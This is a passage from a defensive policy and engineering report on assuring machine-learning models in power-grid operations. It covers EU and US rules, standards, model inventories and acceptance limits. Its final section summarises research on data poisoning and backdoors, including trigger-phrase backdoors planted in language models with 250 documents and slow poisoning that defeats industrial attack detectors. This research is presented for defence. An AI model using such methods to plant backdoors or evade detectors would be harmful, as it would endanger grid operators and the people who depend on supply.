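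Law firms differ on how much this covers. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category narrow, because a system must meet several conditions at once. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the failure test also covers systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. Both firms were commenting on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on May 19, 2026, before the Omnibus became law. The Commission took comments until July 23, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The final guidelines will not settle the matter, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

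The preamble to the original Act supports the narrow reading. It describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its example is water-pressure monitoring.

Suppose the invented operator ran its grid in the EU. It could describe the forecast's purpose as scheduling generation efficiently, which is not a safety function. The failure test is harder to apply. A forecast that is 700 MW too low could contribute to a blackout, which would endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home, but the reserves and the dispatcher are both safeguards against that. The assistant is a stronger candidate for high-risk status because it changes generators' output itself. It is also unclear whether drift counts as a "failure or malfunctioning", since a drifting model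 still runs as its designers built it.

The provider, the company that develops the system, makes this judgement first. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official name of the Omnibus, the provider also determines the system's intended purpose. A provider whose system falls under Annex III can claim an exemption if the system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would deny that exemption to any system that makes a specific recommendation, so the invented assistant, which recommends starting a gas unit at three o'clock, could not use it. The forecast might qualify as a general input to the dispatcher's decision, but it is more than background information because it determines how much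 generation to schedule.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. These safeguards do not cover a provider that concludes its system was never a safety component, because it then has nothing to register.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

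The Act divides obligations between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A utility that buys a forecasting product is normally the deployer, and the vendor is the provider. The invented operator would be both because it built its own model.

Article 15 comes closest to imposing a legal duty on drift. A high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. For the invented forecast, the instructions might give an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 200 MW. After the data centres open and the average error rises to 300 MW, a regulator could compare the declared figure with the actual one. None of the security rules in the previous section allows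 an auditor to do this. However, the Act does not define "appropriate", and a provider that declared a standard deviation of 500 MW would find its declared accuracy much easier to maintain.

Article 15 also requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training. This requirement would cover the predictive-maintenance model that learns from technicians who replace every part it flags.

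Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. In the Council of the European Union's (2026) copy of the text, this applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The provision does not cover accuracy, so drift still falls under the AI Act.

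Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the geographical and functional setting in which the system will work. Providers must track where the data came from and how staff prepared them, which would help an investigator trace a poisoned batch once someone had noticed it.

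Under Article 12 the system must record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it works. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. Their monitoring is important for detecting drift because a vendor in another country cannot see, for example, that a utility's customers have bought air conditioners. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, three months before the duties start, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

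Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties go well beyond PER-003, the NERC standard on certified operators, but they do not require approval before each action or set a minimum time for review. The invented assistant could keep making small changes by itself, provided that the dispatcher had a realistic chance of noticing and reversing a bad one.

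Breaking these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider of an infrastructure system assesses its own compliance before the system goes into service, and no outside body has to test the model.

### When the duties start, and which systems escape them

The duties for infrastructure systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in products covered by Annex I to August 2, 2028. The European Union says it did this partly because delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

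Systems already in service on the new date stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Monthly retraining puts new data into the same design, so it probably does not count as a significant change. A private operator could put a forecasting system into service in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years. This exemption favours older designs, which are the most exposed to drift.

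The standards matter because the Act uses words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which European standards bodies are supposed to turn into testable requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the Commission has reviewed a standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the standard gives a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a provider following it meets the corresponding legal duties. Using the standard remains optional, but a provider that does not use it must show by other means that it meets those duties.

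Only one such standard exists so far. EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) from CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the standards. It gained its legal status on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises its work. The more technical standards, which would specify how engineers can show adequate accuracy or data quality, are still in development.

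European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines for the standards, April 2025 and then August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). With that quarter almost over, it would be optimistic to expect a complete set long before December 2027.

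### US guidance and one state law

No federal law in the United States gives operators comparable duties for their AI models. The most detailed official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published on December 3, 2025. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

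The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand AI, including its particular risks and the danger that staff lose their manual skills. They should consider whether AI suits the task or an established method would do. They should set up governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing on equipment outside production. They should also build in oversight and failsafe practices so that the process can continue when the AI fails.

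The advice on drift from CISA and its partners is better than anything in the security rules. They tell operators to list their AI components, log inputs and outputs, set safe operating bounds that reveal drift, and fix thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems when performance drops too low. Those thresholds are effectively acceptance limits. The agencies don't suggest values for them, which is understandable because the same document has to cover systems as different as dams and railways.

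Their worked example shows how easily an operator could avoid the difficult task of setting acceptable error rates. A fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and caps the model's use of network bandwidth at 80%. But it requires only that false alarms be "rare" and that detection be "reliable". An auditor could check the bandwidth cap, but engineers could disagree about whether a model that misses one failure in ten is reliable.

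The guidance on poisoning is less detailed, and the agencies mostly refer readers to other guides for specific methods of protecting data. They advise operators to protect their datasets against deliberate and accidental corruption, control who can change them, and include poisoning in their threat models. They also recommend continuously refining models with new OT data, which gives an attacker a new opportunity to poison the data at every update.

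The agencies are firmer about semi-autonomous decisions. They advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls OT without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The concern about speed applies even to an accurate model, so it still holds although models have improved considerably in the year since the agencies gave this advice.

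The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly aligned with IT environments, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They add that AI decisions can be hard to trace or explain to an auditor, and they leave open whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for OT. An operator can therefore follow all four principles and still be unable to certify its model for a safety function, which is a good reason to keep protective relays and similar equipment independent of the model.

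All of this is voluntary, as the disclaimer states, but an operator can make parts of it binding on a vendor by contract. The agencies suggest asking for the right to switch AI features off, and for notice when the vendor finds signs that its product can give improper advice. A large utility may well get such terms, but a small one buying a standard product has less bargaining power.

NIST is planning more specific guidance, a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure that will apply its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to these sectors. It published a concept note in April 2026. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, give examples of features that could make such systems more trustworthy. In one, staff watch a plant-monitoring system for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". This uses the idea of an operating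 domain and addresses the cause of drift directly. Other examples include optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert human supervisors. The note is two pages long and sets no requirements. The project page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, dates from the same week and invites people to join a community that will comment on the work.

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is further along. It groups its advice under the outcomes of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as "protect" and "recover". It covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and defence against attackers who use AI. Only the first applies directly to the invented forecast. Because the profile deals with cybersecurity risk, it will probably help more with poisoning than with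 drift. The December 2025 version is a preliminary draft, a stage before NIST's usual first public draft, and comments closed on January 30, 2026. NIST presents it as a companion to COSAiS, which covers individual controls.

At least one state has gone beyond guidance and imposed a binding duty. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment. It also requires those who deploy an AI system that controls critical infrastructure to develop a risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The duty is light, because a policy could satisfy it without setting an acceptance limit for any model. It may also not apply to a model whose forecasts only advise a dispatcher, because the law covers systems that "control" infrastructure.

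### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. An organisation that adopts it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, and chooses from a list of controls, including some for data quality, data origin and monitoring in operation. An accredited auditor can then certify the organisation's AI management system. The standard binds only organisations that choose it or accept it in a contract.

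The certificate covers how the organisation works. The invented operator could review its forecast every month, record the average error and discuss it in committee, and an auditor could find all of this in order while the average error stands at 300 MW. A good auditor would ask why the committee had not acted, so certification does put some pressure on the operator. But the standard contains no accuracy figure for a demand forecast, so two certified utilities could have forecasts of very different quality.

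ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, takes a more technical approach. Its specification TS 104 223, which CISA and its partners list among the top AI standards, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI has since turned it into a full European Standard, EN 304 223. The requirements run from design to disposal and include protecting training data, designing systems so that people can oversee them, and analysing logs for unexpected behaviour over time. The standard lists data drift and data poisoning as possible causes of such behaviour. Security standards rarely mention drift, but ETSI is concerned with changes that could affect security, and a forecast that worsens because of new air conditioners is a borderline case. The standard is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

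The table compares the instruments that have reached a final form, which leaves out both NIST profiles.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds, and from when | Drift | Data poisoning | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; for infrastructure, from December 2, 2027 | Consistent accuracy and monitoring in use, at a level the provider declares | Measures against manipulated training data, where appropriate | People must be able to override and stop the system |
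| Montana Right to Compute Act | Law | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure in Montana; signed April 2025 | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty beyond a risk-management policy |
| EN 18286 | Standard with legal effect under the AI Act | Providers that choose it; recognised since October 14, 2026 | Management procedures, no accuracy figure | Management procedures | Management procedures |
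| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | Organisations that choose it; available since 2023 | A process for monitoring | Processes for data quality and origin | Assigned responsibilities |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Organisations that choose it; first version 2025 | Log analysis, for security reasons | Protection of data and models | Design that allows oversight |
| Joint guidance by CISA and partners | Voluntary guidance | Nobody; available since December 3, 2025 | Thresholds for returning to non-AI methods | Data protection and threat modelling | Limits on active control without a person |

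### An attempt to score the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure how much AI frameworks leave out. It examines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded a concern wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security. Four industry experts then validated the findings.

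The researchers found 136 concerns. By their count, NIST's framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the ICO toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI scored worst on exposure to attack, at 0.51 on their own index. Vague or incomplete instructions were a major cause of the concerns in all three.

The researchers agreed closely on whether a concern existed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.84 and 0.90. It did not measure agreement on how likely and how severe each concern is, which also affects the scores. The group settled differences on those ratings by discussion and discarded concerns on which it could not reach a consensus.

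The scale can also misrank risks to infrastructure. Likelihood runs from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, so multiplying the two, which is the usual method, gives a frequent but negligible event a score of 5 and an unlikely catastrophe a score of 4. A grid operator would rank them the other way round. The two decimal places in 69.23% probably overstate the precision, since nine out of 13 gives the same figure.

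The percentages are shares of the problems that these researchers found, so the 69% figure for NIST's framework does not mean that a utility using it is 69% unprotected. The study did not test whether organisations using the frameworks suffered more attacks, and it did not examine the AI Act or any guidance written for OT. The researchers also acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards. Their study is useful as a list of vague passages, and it supports the view that following a general AI framework is weak evidence of security.

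### Should the duties be binding?

The EU's experience is the best argument for keeping the rules voluntary. The EU set its duties in 2024, before the standards meant to explain them existed, and then had to postpone the duties by 16 months. AI is changing much faster than NERC or the EU can amend a rule, whereas CISA and its partners could publish usable advice without waiting for anyone else and can revise it when the technology changes.

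Cost is also a serious objection, especially for small utilities. Documenting a model takes roughly as much work for a town of 20,000 people as for a large region, but the town has far fewer customers to pay for it. A small utility might replace a good machine-learning forecast with a worse method that needs no paperwork. To ease this burden, the Omnibus lets smaller providers submit simplified documentation.

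On the other hand, OT operators have a long record of not following good advice, from adopting secure protocols to changing default passwords. Voluntary acceptance limits seem unlikely to spread faster than voluntary password changes did, particularly when a drifting model causes no visible trouble until reserves run out. The operator that saves the money also bears only part of the cost of a blackout.

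Binding duties on vendors can even help small utilities. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy to every customer, including those too small to negotiate for the information, whereas voluntary guidance can only recommend that they ask for it.

The case for a narrow binding duty therefore seems stronger than for a broad one. A regulator could require each operator to set an acceptance limit for any model that affects supply, measure the model's performance against it, and record what the operator did when the model fell short. Guidance could cover the methods. The duty would be easy to meet for a demand forecast, because the actual peak is known by the end of the day. It would be much harder for a model that predicts transformer failures, because the operator may wait years to learn whether a warning was right.

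## Listing the models in use and stating what each is relied on to do

Assurance starts with an inventory, because an operator cannot set an acceptance limit for a model it does not know it has. Most operators already keep a list of their equipment and software, but it will miss many models because it records what the operator bought, installed or connected, and a model is often built into one of those items.

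### Why an ordinary asset list misses models

A model inside a vendor's product has no name or version number of its own. CISA and its partners say some OT devices now come with built-in AI, and some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies. If a firmware update adds such a model, the asset list shows only a new firmware version. A cloud forecasting service may not appear on the list at all, since the operator owns neither the server nor the software. A spreadsheet where an engineer has fitted a curve to last year's demand looks like any other document.

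Asking staff is not a reliable way to find out which tools use machine learning. When NERC interviewed staff about their tools, some did not know that a forecasting tool used machine learning, and others wrongly thought that one did. Overlooking a machine learning model is the worse mistake, because nobody will check it for drift. Mistaking a conventional statistical forecast for machine learning does little harm, because such forecasts drift too, and CISA and its partners note that their guidance can also apply to them. The simplest policy is to list every tool fitted to past data, whether or not it counts as AI.

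A better way to find the models is to start from decisions. The invented operator could list every decision that affects supply, such as how much generation to schedule, and trace each one back to the numbers behind it. The schedule relies on the assistant, which relies on the demand forecast, which relies on feeder readings and a weather company's temperature forecast. That temperature forecast may also come from a learned model. CISA and its partners also advise operators to list whatever relies on each AI component, which means tracing the same chain forwards.

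### Unapproved use by staff and vendors

Staff also use AI tools without approval. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 people, mostly senior, at 27 Australian energy, water and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. They believe they are the first to gather data on unapproved AI use, or "shadow AI", in critical infrastructure. All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI, and the exception had blocked unapproved tools early. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft, summarise and research, and some had uploaded engineering drawings or regulatory submissions. Nobody reported unapproved AI agents or any safety-critical use.

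The researchers argue that unapproved use gradually erodes assurance. An operator can look compliant while losing the ability to show how staff produced a document or reached a decision. The interviews are good evidence that such use is common and often unrecorded. They are weaker evidence of harm, since interviewees described privacy breaches and leaks of commercial information but no major incident.

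The sample is small, was recruited through professional networks and relies on what managers chose to report, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for all operators. The reported absence of agents is also less certain than the reported use of chatbots, because managers can only report what they have noticed. One manager said staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and management found out only when the builders wanted to share them.

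Interviewees complained that vendors switched on AI features in products the operator had already approved, mentioned the features only in small print, or changed the underlying model without notice. An inventory based on purchase records could therefore be out of date after the next software update.

Banning unapproved tools may make the inventory less complete. Several interviewees expected bans to push staff onto personal devices, where the operator cannot see what they use, and many organisations preferred to monitor use and talk to staff. If an engineer at the invented operator uses a chatbot to fill gaps in the feeder readings, the forecasting model is then trained partly on the output of a model missing from the inventory. The operator needs to know this, and the engineer is more likely to admit it if there is no punishment.

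### What an entry should record

A useful entry in the model list has nine fields: owner, purpose, data sources, supplier, version, the decisions that depend on the model, operating domain, acceptance limit and fallback. An asset list often already includes the supplier and version. The owner should be someone with the authority to withdraw the model, which may rule out the person who built it.

Each model's stated purpose needs to be specific, because people find new uses for a model that works. "Forecasts demand" would cover almost any use, while "Forecasts today's peak, each morning, for scheduling generation" shows that nobody has tested the model for planning next month's line repairs. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found the same problem with approved AI tools, which staff used in ways that nobody had assessed.

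### What a bill of materials for AI adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components so a buyer can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The current baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries. Its 17 data fields include each component's name, version, producer and hash. The baseline covers AI software but has no fields specific to AI. A supplier may also leave out files that contain no code, which would include training data and arguably model weights.

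The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed about 50 elements for that purpose, some carried over from ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs). For a model, they include its known limitations, how the producer trained it, and which earlier model it came from. For a dataset, they include its origin, its processing history, and statistics such as its average and range. A utility with cold winters could learn from the range that a vendor's training data contained no temperatures below freezing.

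These elements would help an operator fill in the data sources, supplier and version, and part of the operating domain. They would not show whether a forecast is accurate. The G7's examples of operational performance include uptime and response time, so a forecast that arrived on time but was 300 MW too low every day would score well. The group also considered a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help a buyer judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against this, noting that countries may address autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements.

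Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that the G7's list is not a true minimum in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology. The list is voluntary, and some elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two vendors could fill them in quite differently. They want customers to ask for bills of materials in contracts, but warn that demanding them before the industry agrees on the contents could make vendors spend money on data with little value. The list will probably change as AI develops, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency. For now, an operator can use the list as a set of questions for vendors, but a completed list is not proof of quality.

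### When a vendor will not disclose its training data

A vendor may have a good reason to withhold information, such as a duty to keep other customers' data confidential, but the operator should first find out whether the vendor has the information at all. CISA and its partners expect an SBOM's author to say whether missing component data is unknown or withheld, and say that customers may treat the SBOM as incomplete if essential data is withheld. It is more worrying if the vendor does not have the information, because a vendor that cannot trace its training data will struggle to find poisoned records in it. A vendor whose system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act should at least have the information by December 2027.

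An operator can learn a good deal without seeing the data. It could ask the vendor:

- which years, regions and weather conditions the data cover
- which earlier model, if any, the vendor started from
- whether the vendor will train on the operator's data, and where it will store them
- where the model runs, and whether it works without a connection to the vendor's cloud
- how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model, and whether the operator can keep the old version

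The questions about hosting, data use and cloud connections follow the advice of CISA and its partners on buying OT products.

The operator can then run the product alongside its current method for a season, using its own readings but not acting on the results. This trial measures accuracy on the operator's customers, which no description of training data can do. The trial offers less protection against poisoning, because an attacker can train a model to behave normally until a rare input appears. If the vendor will neither answer the questions nor allow a trial, even a small utility with no bargaining power can keep the product away from decisions that affect supply.

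### Ranking models by consequence

A large operator may find hundreds of models, too many to examine equally closely. It can rank them by the worst plausible result of an unnoticed wrong output, and separate models with similar results by how much time there would be for staff to step in. Ranking by likelihood multiplied by severity instead could put frequent, trivial faults above a rare blackout.

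The invented operator might also have a model that predicts transformer failures and a chatbot that drafts public outage notices. A bad demand forecast could leave customers without power the same afternoon, and the assistant could act on it before anyone checked it. A missed transformer fault could black out a district, but engineers have other inspections and usually weeks to find it. A wrong outage notice would cause confusion and complaints, but an employee reads each one before it goes out. The forecasting model therefore ranks first, the transformer model second and the chatbot last.

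Ranking by technical novelty would probably reverse that order. The chatbot is the newest technology of the three. Zheng, in slides from the New England grid operator ISO-NE, describes load forecasting as the most successful application of AI and machine learning in grid operations. People trust a forecast that has a long record of success, which is partly why an error could do so much damage. Yet the CIP standards might not cover the forecast, given their 15-minute test.

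A model should rank at least as high as the most serious decision that depends on it. If an error in the weather company's temperature forecast could put the demand forecast off by 700 MW, the temperature forecast also belongs near the top. Novelty still matters because people are more likely to misjudge what a new kind of system could do. If the vendor added a feature that let the chatbot send instructions to repair crews, the operator would have to rank it again.

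The highest-ranked models need all nine fields and a proper trial. The chatbot's entry may need only an owner, a purpose and a supplier. This keeps the work manageable for a small utility, which may have only two or three models that could interrupt supply.

### Setting the limits for the invented forecast

The acceptance limit for the hypothetical forecast depends on how large an error the 600 MW reserve can cover. Let *m* be the average error (actual minus forecast) and *s* the standard deviation of the errors. The reserve runs out when an error exceeds 600 MW, which is (600 − *m*)/*s* standard deviations above the average. In the trial, *m* was zero and *s* was 200 MW, so the reserve would run out about once in two years.

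The operator now has to decide how much worse than that it would tolerate. Suppose it accepts five such days a year, because the dispatcher can usually buy emergency power from neighbouring grids, at a high price. Five days are about 1.4% of a year, and on a bell curve 1.4% of errors lie more than 2.2 standard deviations above the average. The model may therefore stay in use as long as

*m* + 2.2*s* ≤ 600 MW

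In the trial, the left side was 440 MW. If the standard deviation stays at 200 MW, the average error can rise to 160 MW before the model reaches its limit. With the new data centres, the average error is 300 MW and the left side is 740 MW, so the operator must withdraw the model. If the average error stays at zero, the standard deviation can rise to about 270 MW. The operator should not treat 160 MW and 270 MW as separate limits, because a model at both values would pass each test, but its errors would still exhaust the reserve on about 19 days a year.

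The choice of five days is a judgement about cost and risk. The person responsible for supply should make it, and should do so before deployment, when nobody has an interest in keeping a failing model. Since a bell curve understates extreme misses, a cautious operator would use a multiplier higher than 2.2. The calculation also assumes that the full 600 MW is available for forecast errors. If the operator needs 200 MW of it in case a power station breaks down, only 400 MW remains, and the model fails before its first day in service. (The formula covers only forecasts that are too low. Forecasts that are too high waste money, so the operator would need a separate limit based on cost.)

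Some grid operators vary their reserves. AEMO, the Australian market operator, developed a model, the Forecast Uncertainty Measure, that sets reserves based on the weather, the time of day and historical data. Such an operator could use each day's reserve in the formula instead of 600 MW. But if the reserve grew whenever the forecast got worse, the forecast might never fail the test, and customers would pay for the drift through higher reserve costs. Capping the reserve used in the formula would prevent this.

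The operator also uses the trial to set the operating domain. Suppose temperatures in the trial reached 38 °C but exceeded 35 °C on only four days. Four errors are too few to estimate a standard deviation, so the domain should end at 35 °C. The domain should also limit changes that do not appear in the model's inputs. A new factory that added 160 MW to the peak could use up the whole allowance for average error, so the operator might set a limit of 100 MW of new large-customer demand since the last retraining. On a day outside the domain, the operator should use the fallback because there is too little evidence to rely on the forecast, even though it may still be right.

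The fallback here is yesterday's actual peak, adjusted by a fixed rule for the change in temperature. If its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 300 MW, the same formula gives a reserve of 660 MW, so the operator must be able to find another 60 MW whenever it withdraws the model. One advantage of this cruder method is that yesterday's peak already includes demand from any data centre that was running then.

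The completed entry for this invented forecast would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of system operations, who can withdraw the model |
| Purpose | Forecast today's peak demand, each morning, for scheduling generation |
| Data sources | Feeder readings, calendar, temperature forecast from a weather company |
| Supplier | Built in-house, with an outside numerical library |
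| Version | Date of the latest monthly retraining and hash of the model file |
| Decisions that depend on it | The dispatcher's generation schedule; the assistant's recommendations and the small changes it makes itself |
| Operating domain | Forecast temperature no higher than 35 °C; no more than 100 MW of new large-customer demand since the last retraining |
| Acceptance limit | Average error plus 2.2 standard deviations no higher than 600 MW |
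| Fallback | Yesterday's peak adjusted for temperature, with a reserve of 660 MW |

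## Checking training data and limiting what poisoning can do

Falsified feeder readings or temperatures can enter the hypothetical forecasting model when the operator retrains it each month. The operator can check the data before training and choose training methods that limit the damage from any falsified data that passes the checks.

### What a poisoning attack can aim for

AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), the catalogue of attacks behind NIST's planned overlays, sorts poisoning attacks mainly by their goal. An availability attack lowers a model's accuracy on nearly everything. If an attacker scrambled the feeder readings at random, the forecast would get worse on most days and the operator would see its errors grow. NIST therefore considers such attacks usually detectable, though it prefers to stop them before the model goes into service.

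A targeted attack changes the output in a few chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. False readings for the hottest afternoons could produce a forecast that is accurate for most of the year but 700 MW too low when reserves are tightest. Ten such days would raise the year's average error by only about 19 MW. NIST calls these attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for those that corrupt the predictions for a whole subgroup of cases.

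A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For a forecasting model, the trigger might be an odd combination of readings on a few feeders. The attacker has to tamper with the data before training and again on the day of the attack, so the operator has two chances to stop the attack.

Attackers can also change the trained model itself, which NIST calls model poisoning. A hash check catches this only if the attacker made the change after the vendor recorded the hash.

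### Experiments on language models

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested, on language models, researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training text to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

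One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In separate experiments, the number of corrupted examples also mattered more than their share during fine-tuning, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

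Outnumbering the poisoned samples with clean training data did not protect the models that Souly and colleagues trained, probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger and so does not train the model to stop responding to it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its US, British and New Zealand counterparts suggested this defence in their May 2025 joint guidance on AI data security, and these results cast doubt on that suggestion.

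The figure of 250 does not apply to a demand forecast. Three years of daily peaks give only 1,096 training examples, so 250 would be almost a quarter of the data. Falsifying a feeder reading also requires access to a meter, a network link or a database, whereas anyone can publish a web page that a language model may later train on. The share of false data matters a great deal in an attack that simply lowers a forecast, because the model fits something close to an average and clean readings offset the false ones.

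Backdoors can also be planted in models other than language models. *BACKTIME* (2024) and *BadTime* (2025) both describe backdoor attacks on models that forecast several time series at once, as a model trained on many feeders may do. An operator should therefore not assume that a suspicious batch is harmless because it is small, or that a model is safe because its average accuracy is good. If the assistant in the control room is built on a vendor's language model, the findings on language models apply to it much more directly.

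### Experiments on water and power data

The experiments closest to a working plant test detectors, which are models that learn how equipment normally behaves and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Operators retrain detectors on live data because plants change. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) showed how an attacker could exploit this retraining. The experiments used data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for such tests. The simulated attacker controlled one water-level sensor, knew everything about the detector, and wanted it to accept a false reading that would cause a tank to drain or overflow.

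Only readings that raised no alarm went into retraining, so the attacker had to move the false level gradually. All seven attacks succeeded against a detector that examined two consecutive readings at a time, most after one or two false samples. When the detector examined 30 readings, the simpler of two attack methods still succeeded in six cases, but one of those took 32 samples instead of one. Lowering alarm thresholds and running two detectors side by side also helped. On artificial signals, an attack that needed eight samples against one detector and five against the other needed 62 against the pair.

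Kravchik and colleagues add that the attacker often had to supply more false data than the detector's original training set contained. In a real plant, staff might well notice something wrong before then. But the attack is still a serious problem for the joint guidance's rule of thumb that slow change probably means drift and abrupt change probably means an attack, because an attacker who knows the rule will change the data slowly.

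Data can also be contaminated by accident, for instance when someone files the records of an attack as normal operation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 detectors, again using SWaT, with between 1% and 10% bad data added to their training sets. Detectors that judge a reading by its distance from similar ones were affected most. This makes sense, because an attack reading no longer looks isolated once the training set contains others like it. Several statistical methods were fairly robust, and the neural networks fell in between.

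Accuracy on clean data did not predict which detectors would still perform well with contaminated data, so an operator choosing between two models should test both on deliberately contaminated data. The experiment used only one testbed and did not include attacks designed against a particular model. Principal component analysis, one of the more robust methods, has failed against poisoning designed to defeat it in earlier work that Ozbek and colleagues cite.

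The review *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes a demand-forecasting experiment in which researchers altered the load data, the temperature data, or both. All three attacks made the forecast worse, even with detectors in place. An operator that guards its meters but accepts any temperature the weather company sends is therefore still vulnerable. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) studies systems closer to the invented assistant, neural networks that turn demand into generator settings. It finds that small changes to their training data can lead to settings that cost more than necessary or break the grid's physical limits.

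### Whether anyone has done this to a real operator

All of these are experiments in which the researchers gave the attacker access to the data. NIST lists three real-world cases, none involving infrastructure. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. All three systems learned continuously from data that outsiders could supply.

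*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (Song and Wang, 2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts, but does not describe it as poisoning.

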